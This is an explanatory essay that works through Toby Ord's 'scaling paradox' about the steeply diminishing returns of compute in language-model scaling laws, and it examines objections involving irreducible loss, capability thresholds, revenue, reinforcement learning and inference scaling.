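# Toby Ord's "Scaling Paradox": poor returns to compute and the pace of AI progress

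## What is the scaling paradox, and how does Ord derive it?

The scaling paradox is a puzzle about the returns to computing power in artificial intelligence. Since about 2020, AI companies have rapidly improved their language models, largely by making them bigger and training them with far more computing power. Yet the statistical laws that encouraged this approach imply very poor returns, because each further small gain in the quantity they describe requires multiplying the computing power again. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, named the puzzle in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published on 13 January 2025.

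### Pre-training, loss and compute

Companies train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two stages. Ord's essay mostly concerns the first, pre-training. The model reads the beginning of a passage from a very large collection of text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence it produces. Those techniques include the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave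 as a helpful assistant, as Jared Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

To see how well pre-training has worked, researchers test the model on text that they kept out of the training. For each token they take the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm of that probability and drop the minus sign. The average over many tokens is the loss, and lower is better. A model that spread its bets evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gives the right token a chance of about one in 400, and a loss of 3 means about one in 20. (The numbers 400 and 20 are the model's "perplexity", the measure in Pachocki's title, so perplexity and loss carry the same information.)

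Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters that trains on ten billion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### The laws of 2020

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to compute, model size or the amount of data. Ord starts from the best-known set, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. At a fixed number of parameters, the shape of the network mattered very little. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss.

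Scale had a large and surprisingly regular effect on loss, which followed a power law in each resource. Loss fell as compute to the power −0.050, as the amount of data to the power −0.095, and as the number of parameters to the power −0.076. Each relation holds only when the other resources are plentiful, and the one for compute also assumes that researchers split their budget optimally between model size and data. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude.

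Exponents this close to zero mean that large increases in input yield only small improvements. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), and doubling compute lowers it by 3.4%. Kaplan and colleagues noted in passing that power laws bring diminishing returns. Ord went further by working out how severely returns diminish and asking why so few people seemed to mind.

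### From a small exponent to a 20th power

Loss measures how bad a model is, which makes its exponents awkward to think about. Ord therefore defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, 1/L, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 20th root of compute (compute to the power 0.05). This is slower than the growth from taking the square root of compute four times in a row, which gives the 16th root.

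He then turns the relation around and asks how much compute a given accuracy requires. If accuracy *a* grows as the 20th root of compute *C*, then compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy:

C = k × a²⁰

where *k* is a constant. The same step gives 1/0.095, or roughly 11, for data and 1/0.076, or roughly 13, for parameters.

| Resource | Exponent in the 2020 law | Power of accuracy at which it grows | Increase needed to halve the loss |
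|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | −0.050 | 20th | about 1,000,000 times |
| Data | −0.095 | 11th | about 1,500 times |
| Parameters | −0.076 | 13th | about 9,000 times |

The figure of a million is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because doubling accuracy requires doubling compute 20 times. Ord reads the same number off the compute chart in the 2020 paper, which measures compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). As compute increases a millionfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days, the loss drops from about 6 to about 3. The fitted formula, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05, gives similar values of 5.95 and 2.98.

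The exponent of 20 can be roughly recovered from the factors that make up training compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, times the number of tokens that the model processes between one adjustment and the next, times the number of adjustments. According to the fits in the 2020 paper, the most compute-efficient way to raise accuracy is to increase these roughly in proportion to accuracy to the powers of 13, 5 and 1.3. Because the three quantities are multiplied, their exponents add up to a little over 19, close to the 20 obtained by fitting compute directly. Most of the increase in compute therefore comes from using larger models.

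The original charts by Kaplan and colleagues look so encouraging because they stretch each axis separately to fit the data. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications, and a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The horizontal axis spans many factors of ten and the vertical axis only about half of one, yet the line runs from one corner to the opposite one. Ord points out that a reader can learn nothing from how steep the line looks. With the same scale on both axes, the compute line would drop one unit for every 20 it ran across, a tilt of about three degrees.

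### The GPT models as an example

Ord uses OpenAI's GPT series as an illustration. By his figures, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so compute rose about 70-fold at each step. At an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase multiplies the loss by 70^−0.05, or 0.81, a fall of about 19%. Together, the two steps increase compute 5,000-fold and lower the loss by about 35%.

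Ord agrees that people who used these models noticed a large difference each time, but he says one should expect that for the money. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he compared the models to a £1 bottle of wine and a £70 one, and said the buyer of the £70 bottle would certainly hope to taste the difference.

The 19% for the step to GPT-4 is a rather bold extrapolation, which assumes that the 2020 law continued to hold. Kaplan and colleagues saw that their laws would eventually contradict each other. Their recipe for efficient training adds data slowly as compute grows, so at some point the compute law would predict a lower loss than that much data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, to within a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail by then. GPT-4 used more compute than even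 the upper end of that range. The "Chinchilla" law, which DeepMind fitted in 2022, has since replaced the 2020 law for most purposes. Ord thinks it makes the picture slightly worse, because its curve bends away from a power law towards smaller returns to compute.

### Power laws and logarithmic returns

The Forethought essay also describes scaling more harshly. It opens with OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's scores on competition mathematics, where Ord sees logarithmic returns, meaning that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. These returns are worse than those of a power law, where multiplying compute by the same factor brings an equal *proportional* gain.

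Suppose that raising accuracy from 1 to 2 requires a millionfold increase in compute. Under a power law, doubling it again from 2 to 4 requires another millionfold increase. Under logarithmic returns, each additional point requires a millionfold increase, so going from 2 to 4 requires a trillionfold increase. Computer scientists often draw the line between tractable and intractable problems roughly between requirements that grow as a power of the goal and requirements that grow exponentially with it, which puts pre-training on the tractable side. Ord responds that the powers computer scientists have in mind are rarely higher than 3, and that few of them would call a problem tractable if its requirements grew as the 20th power.

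In practice the distinction is also hard to see, because an exponent of 0.05 makes a power law look logarithmic for a very long way. Take an accuracy of 1 and multiply compute by 70: the power law gives 1.24. Multiply by 70 again and it gives 1.53. The gains are 0.24 and 0.29. Logarithmic returns that began with the same gain would repeat it exactly and arrive at 1.47. After a 5,000-fold increase in compute, then, the two curves differ by only about 4%, and a handful of scattered data points would not separate them. (The mathematical reason is that C^0.05 equals e raised to 0.05 × ln C, and e raised to a small number *x* is very nearly 1 + *x*. As long as 0.05 × ln C stays small, accuracy rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.)

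### Where steady progress comes from

These laws relate loss to compute, not to time, so how much loss falls in a year depends on how much compute companies add that year.

Compute for leading models has grown exponentially. Ord used an estimate of fourfold growth a year from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. If compute grows by a constant factor *g* every year, each year's growth multiplies the loss by a constant, *g*^−0.05. For fourfold growth that constant is 0.933, so the loss falls by about 7% a year and halves in ten years. Better algorithms make it fall faster. Ord cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so "effective compute", which includes those savings, grew about twelvefold a year. At that rate, the loss falls by about 12% a year and halves in five and a half years. Ord stresses that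 such savings lower the constant in front of the formula but don't change the exponent.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives a newer figure of fivefold growth a year since 2020. Using it changes the result very little, to 8% a year from compute alone.

On Ord's account, progress is "steady" in the sense that exponentially growing inputs produce constant percentage gains. Answering readers' questions in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that there are "steady gains, but they are coming from exponentially increasing inputs". He added that inputs cannot grow like this forever, so the gains cannot last forever either.

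If compute only doubled each year, the loss would fall by 3.4% a year and take 20 years to halve. If companies instead added the same amount of compute every year, the loss would fall by a smaller percentage each time. It would drop by 3.4% when they went from one unit to two, but by only 0.5% when they went from ten to eleven.

A constant yearly rate follows from constant growth, though, and real growth can vary. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. For the loss to fall seven times faster, either effective compute must have started growing much faster or the old exponent must have stopped applying.

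### Impressive per year, poor per dollar

Ord thinks neither the admirers of scaling nor the pessimists are mistaken, because they measure progress against different things. Progress per year has been impressive, at a pace he calls "heady", but progress per unit of compute or per dollar has been poor and is probably getting worse on most measures. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, so by the 2020 law each 8% reduction in loss costs 3.5 times as much as the one before. Ord grants that building data centres this quickly is an amazing feat of logistics, but he says that for most people it counts as a cost.

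Ord thinks the laws still excited people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, an author of the 2020 paper who now runs Anthropic, because there was enormous room to spend more. An academic computer scientist who did the sums would have found that good performance required a larger experiment than any university department had ever run, and would have looked for another method. The pioneers of scaling did the same sums and saw that the cost was not very large for a company. As Ord and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours put it, a company could raise $100 million, and then perhaps ten times that. The engineering was difficult, but it did not require new ideas.

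The regularity of the laws helped. Ord calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling", and predictability is valuable to someone deciding whether to pay for a training run. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still values loss as a research tool partly because it predicts how strong a model will be after pre-training.

The benefits Ord has in mind are also very large, since AI could replace more than half of all human labour and bring forward discoveries that would have taken people centuries. With benefits that large, even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it could be worth the cost. He also allows that revenue may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. Revenue from each generation of models could then fund the next until electricity, chips or data ran short. Models may also at some point become good enough to improve themselves, he acknowledges.

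The inefficiency gives Ord another reason not to expect the current trend to continue unchanged. People acquire general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn. If somebody finds one, companies will be able to run it in the data centres they built for today's methods, and he thinks capabilities could then jump.

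## Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in ability or value?

Ord's millionfold figure depends on his choice to measure progress by the total loss, part of which no model can eliminate. For example, no model can reliably predict the name a novelist has picked for a new character or the numbers in a report of a lottery draw, because the preceding text doesn't determine them. If a measure counts this unavoidable part as error, even a large improvement in the rest will look small.

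### The floor in the Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how large the unavoidable part is. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. *E* is constant. It is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. They trained Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The three terms then come to 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94, and 87% of that is irreducible.

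If a developer splits compute between model size and data in the best way, the two shrinking terms combine into a single power of compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives the result as L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7.

A floor is enough by itself to produce the bend that Ord holds against the Chinchilla law. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the steepness of the line for total loss is 0.155 multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. At a loss of 3 this gives 0.068, and at a loss of 2 only 0.024, which is less than half the 0.050 of the 2020 law. Subtract the floor, however, and the same formula becomes a straight line with a slope of 0.155, about three times as steep as the 2020 line. (The floor may not explain the whole bend. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw curvature in how the best model size grows with compute, which their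 formula does not reproduce.)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. No amount of compute could halve the total, because 1.0 is below the floor. Halving the part above the floor, from 0.31 to 0.155, would lower the total to about 1.85 and take 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute.

The original fit contained mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The DeepMind team later confirmed that it had rounded one exponent too coarsely and that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer. The corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty version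 implied about 70. With the corrected exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute.

| What is halved | Exponent for compute | Increase in compute | Time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, 2020 law | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times | 10 years |
| Loss above the floor, original Chinchilla fit | 0.155 | about 90 times | 3.2 years |
| Loss above the floor, corrected fit | 0.178 | about 49 times | 2.8 years |

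The floor explains only part of the difference between a million and 90. On the 2020 chart, the loss fell from 6 to 3. Subtracting the floor of 1.69 from both figures leaves a fall from 4.31 to 1.31, which works out at about 3,000 times the compute per halving. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different text, but it suggests that differences between the experiments account for the rest.

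The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal, and Ord's own description of loss does not clearly support using the total. He described loss to 80,000 Hours as "how much it's still failing to understand about English text", which better describes the part above the floor, since failing to guess a lottery number is not a failure of understanding. Other measures give different answers. The fall in loss from 6 to 3 cuts perplexity from about 400 to about 20, so the same millionfold increase in compute brings a twentyfold improvement. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that anyone who converts loss into a rising measure of performance has an "inherent freedom" in how to do it.

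Measuring from the floor has its own weakness, because nobody can observe the floor directly. Researchers have to extrapolate it, and the two fits give different values. Reducing the loss from 2.0 to about 1.85 takes 90 times the compute under the original fit but nearly 40,000 times under the corrected fit, which puts the floor much closer to 2.0.

The objection removes the figure of a million, but returns are poor even on the more favorable measure. Ord's 20th power becomes roughly a 6th power, which is still twice his limit of about 3 for a tractable problem. Returns still diminish steeply if the industry must multiply its compute by 50 or 90 to halve the remaining error, and then do so again to halve what is left.

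### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over single tokens, but most useful work requires getting many tokens right, so small differences add up. Fogelson and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a task needs *T* correct tokens in a row and the chance of getting each one right depends only on the loss above the floor. The chance of completing the task is then e raised to minus *T* times the loss above the floor. The table applies this to a ten-token task, starting from a loss of 2.0 and using the original Chinchilla fit.

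| Compute | Total loss | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 90 | 1.85 | 21% |
| 8,100 | 1.77 | 46% |
| 730,000 | 1.73 | 68% |
| 66 million | 1.71 | 82% |

In the first step, the total loss falls by only 8%, but the success rate more than quadruples. A model that nearly always failed becomes worth trying. Later steps bring smaller gains. Once failures are rare, halving the failure rate requires halving the loss above the floor, which takes 90 times the compute. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about three million times the compute. This calculation is crude because it treats tokens as independent and assumes that a single wrong one ruins the answer, whereas real models can sometimes correct a mistake. Still, it explains how a smooth, slow fall in loss can produce a sudden gain in ability, and why progress on any one task then slows.

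Scores on real tests follow a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, against loss and fitted an S-shaped curve. As loss falls, scores hardly move at first, then climb quickly, then level off. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they calculated each model's loss from its size and training data using the Chinchilla law rather than measuring it. The curve therefore relates scores to the resources used in training.

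The reported losses for two of the models in Ord's own example are 5.16 for the large version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3. This fall of about 16% is close to the 19% that the 2020 law predicts for such a step, yet Ord says GPT-3 felt "worlds away" from GPT-2. Until early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's later models on the company's code also fell only slowly while their abilities grew enormously, although part of that growth came from reinforcement learning.

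Ord accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that loss may be "a bad measure", and that the relation between compute and what people feel a model can do "turned out to actually scale really quite well". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that loss might be a distraction and that one should look at revenue or user numbers. Ord agreed that this was a reasonable view.

### From ability to value

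The Forethought essay goes further and raises the possibility that financial returns grow more than proportionally with compute. Each extra dollar would then earn more than the one before, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Ord does not estimate how likely this is.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is much more confident. In his blog post *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) says that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Ord calls this same logarithmic relation unimpressive, but Altman adds that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

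If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If each addition multiplied value by ten, value would grow in proportion to resources, cancelling out the diminishing returns. Super-exponential growth is a stronger claim, because the multiplier itself would keep rising. The first tenfold increase might multiply value by 5, the next by 20 and the one after by 100. The post gives no data for this. Since intelligence has no natural unit, one can only really test the two claims together, as a claim about how value grows with resources.

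A small fall in loss could bring a large gain in value because some work is worth nothing until it is good enough. Nine-tenths of a proof, for example, does not prove a theorem. A single $50,000 query that solves an important research problem could be worth more than any number of $5 queries that fail, so price per unit of average quality can be a poor measure of value. Whether the expensive query is better depends on how often the cheap one succeeds and whether its answers can be checked. If a cheap query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and a computer can check the answer, a thousand attempts cost $5,000 and have about a 63% chance of producing a success, so the expensive query has no advantage. If the chance is one in a billion, or if nobody can tell which of the thousand answers is right, only the expensive query is useful. But if value rises only when ability crosses certain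 thresholds, investors may also spend a great deal between one threshold and the next and get very little for it.

The value of a better model also depends on who is buying it. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so as cheap models improve, she will care less about having the most expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish with tolerable reliability. That length has no upper limit, so the most expensive model may remain more useful to him indefinitely. The same models, with the same losses, would therefore bring shrinking returns for the first engineer and continuing returns for the second.

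### Compute and revenue at OpenAI

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord proposed checking whether a company's revenue rises tenfold when it uses ten times the compute. If revenue only rises fivefold each time, he said, companies may eventually be unable to pay for the next step. This test is slightly too strict, because compute keeps getting cheaper. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates for compute and its cost, ten times the compute costs about six times as much, so a fivefold rise in revenue would still fall slightly short.

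OpenAI has published figures that appear to pass the test easily. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, reports that its compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion, so both roughly tripled each year. Friar says the company firmly believes that more compute would have brought customers and revenue faster.

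Ben West asked Ord about these charts in February 2026, in the discussion thread that Tremlett and Ord hosted. West took OpenAI to be arguing that costs grow exponentially but value does too, so the spending pays off. He contrasted this with a simple calculation in which people earn a constant hourly wage, so a model that can do a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. That gain cannot make up for compute costs that more than double. West thought the calculation was probably too simple, and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

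Ord replied that the match between the two charts was so perfect that it made him "a bit skeptical". He was unsure what the compute figure covered, for instance whether it included research as well as training and serving customers. He mainly objected to the idea that the growth in compute had caused the growth in revenue. If tripling compute triples revenue, the exponent relating them is almost exactly 1.0, compared with about 0.05 for compute and loss. He could believe in such a neat exponent in mathematics or physics, but not for revenue, which also depends on competitors, on how much customers want more intelligence, and on whether new customers are running out. The exponent would also have had to stay near 1.0 while the industry shifted from pre-training to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

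He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. Or the company might be setting its prices so that revenue kept pace with investment. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

Another explanation makes an exponent of 1.0 less surprising than Ord suggests. A company needs compute to answer its customers' queries, and twice as many queries need about twice as much. If most of those gigawatts serve customers, revenue will rise roughly in proportion to compute. Friar describes revenue as a measure of OpenAI's "ability to serve customers". If this explanation is right, the charts are good news for OpenAI's business, but they are weak evidence about whether a model trained with more compute is worth proportionally more. Three years of figures from one company can't distinguish between these explanations,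 and nobody in the thread produced the evidence that West had asked for.

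## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning escape the problem, and what follows for governance?

During the years that Friar's charts cover, AI companies changed how they use compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) to train such models. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. The finished model also needs more compute each time somebody uses it, because it must generate its chain of thought. Researchers call using more compute at this stage inference scaling.

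A company pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes the total roughly as

C ≈ N × D + C_post + d × N × I

where *N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens, *C_post* is the compute for RL and other later training, *d* the number of answers the model gives in its lifetime and *I* the number of tokens per answer. For a model like GPT-4 he takes *N* as 10¹², *D* as 10¹³ and *I* as 1,000. Inference then overtakes pre-training after about ten billion answers. If each answer becomes 100 times longer, it does so after 100 million. (The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures are only rough.)

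### What the o1 chart shows

Ord's October 2025 argument about RL starts from the o1 chart that opens *The Scaling Paradox*. One panel of the chart plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for each answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from both horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that they are logarithmic and that each spans a factor of about 100.

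Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, and on a logarithmic axis halving the slope squares the multiplier, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference takes 100², or 10,000, times more RL. (Without rounding the slope ratio to one half, the scores Ord read off the chart give a little over 4,000.) A later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, fits the higher figure, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL across o1 and o3 together raised the score on a version of the same exam from about 26% to 88%.

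This is weak evidence for a general law, since it comes from one company's charts of one exam. Most companies keep such training curves secret, so Ord could only infer from the similar performance of rival models that other companies weren't getting notably better returns.

### A millionfold increase for one more GPT

Ord then asked how much RL it would take to match one step in the GPT series, which he now rounded to 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more inference has about the same effect as 100 times more training. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so a GPT-sized step would take a million (1,000²) times more RL.

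The result is very sensitive to the first conversion. In his governance paper, Ord cites a range in which ten times more inference is worth about 3 to 10 times more pre-training. A GPT-sized step would then take 100 to 10,000 times more inference and 10,000 to 100 million times more RL. Even the low end would be expensive.

Ord thinks RL scales badly because it supplies little information. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token. In RL, it may generate thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

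RL still brought large gains for little added compute at first, because companies started with so little of it. The first two rows below use Ord's illustrative figures for o1 and o3, and the others continue the same arithmetic.

| RL compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Effect of the latest tenfold increase in RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
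| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord estimated that the industry had by then increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would require almost entirely new spending. Ord calculated that for Grok 4 it would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

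### How much of the gain came from thinking for longer?

If RL is this inefficient, something else must explain why reasoning models improved so much. Earlier the same month, Ord had argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the improvement came from longer chains of thought. He took Epoch AI's test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic released in February 2025, plotted its scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and drew a line through them. He then measured how far the older model, which had no reasoning training, fell below that line. This gap is the gain from RL when answers are the same length. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

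| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ord had to assume that Sonnet 3.7 was based on the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model, his method would overstate RL's contribution. He concedes that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, and that a curve would make the 92% less extreme.

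The 82% measures how much of the improvement customers have to pay for again with every answer, not how much improvement there would have been without RL. An older model told to write 30 times as much would not have gained 28 points, because RL taught Sonnet 3.7 to make use of the extra tokens. Results from one model also can't show whether the gains from the next tenfold increase in RL would divide up in the same way, which Ord names as the more important question.

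### Are AI agents becoming more expensive than people?

Ord turned from exam questions to longer tasks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons had been growing exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether the cost per hour of human work replaced was growing too.

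Ord used a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending for several models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each model's horizon at first grows faster than its cost, but then returns diminish and the curve flattens. The hourly cost is lowest where returns begin to diminish, and that minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. The models cost much more per hour near the top of their range. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, each o3 attempt cost $525 and half of them failed, while an engineer would do the same work for $180.

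Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he lists several weaknesses. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart covers few models, and some of their curves turn up at the end because the models submitted their answers only at the last moment. His definition of where a curve flattens is partly arbitrary. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would have tested the claim directly.

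Rising inference costs make AI less competitive only if models are using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, separates this from the case where costs rise because models are doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them.

A later reanalysis of METR's individual runs found little sign of the rising hourly costs that Ord claimed. It also found that his method inflates the hourly rate. To reach a model's full horizon, the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for its occasional successes on much longer tasks, but Ord divides that limit by the shorter horizon. For GPT-5, a horizon of one to two hours required a limit of more than $10 per task, yet its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. Recent models' successes on tasks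 near their horizons cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. The reanalysis probably understates models' costs somewhat, because they tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any length. But it uses more models than Ord did and measures cost more directly, so his claim that hourly costs are rising now looks doubtful.

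Prices also fall after a model's release. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an Epoch AI analysis in which prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, o3's $350 would drop to between $35 and $70 within a year.

### Does RL have a ceiling?

Online, readers of Ord's RL essay objected that the Grok chart had no numbers and that companies could find more efficient methods instead of scaling up the existing one. Another reader replied that this might happen, but nobody can say whether it would take two years or twenty. Several pointed to new research on how RL scales, mainly *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

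Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems solved, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here *R₀* is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets the steepness. For their best method, *B* was about 2, which means that a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. Beyond that point, more compute adds very little. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run correctly predicted the score at 100,000.

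The ceiling on RL performance can be raised, so it is not necessarily worse than Ord's logarithmic line. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer chains of thought and a larger model also raised it, and the larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. Better pre-training therefore makes RL more productive. Ord's millionfold estimate leaves this out because it assumes that only RL is scaled up.

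Neither side can extrapolate very far. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, and before that a logarithmic line fits just as well. Forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, which is far short of a factor of a million. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

### Newer models and larger budgets

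Evidence from 2026 suggests that longer reasoning has more room left than RL. *More compute, more capability*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the effect of letting models use far more tokens per task. For its cybersecurity tasks, it uses a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold and the horizon 7-fold, so returns diminished, though much less severely than in pre-training.

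Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones. METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. If so, progress can't come only from paying for more tokens.

The gains depend heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models at budgets well above the usual ones:

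| Test | Increase in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

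The o1 chart implies a gain of about 30 points for every tenfold increase in inference compute, and none of these tests shows a gain close to that. The setup was also generous. It counted a task as solved if any of a model's repeated answers was right, and in half of the runs on these tests the model was told whether each answer was correct. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code.

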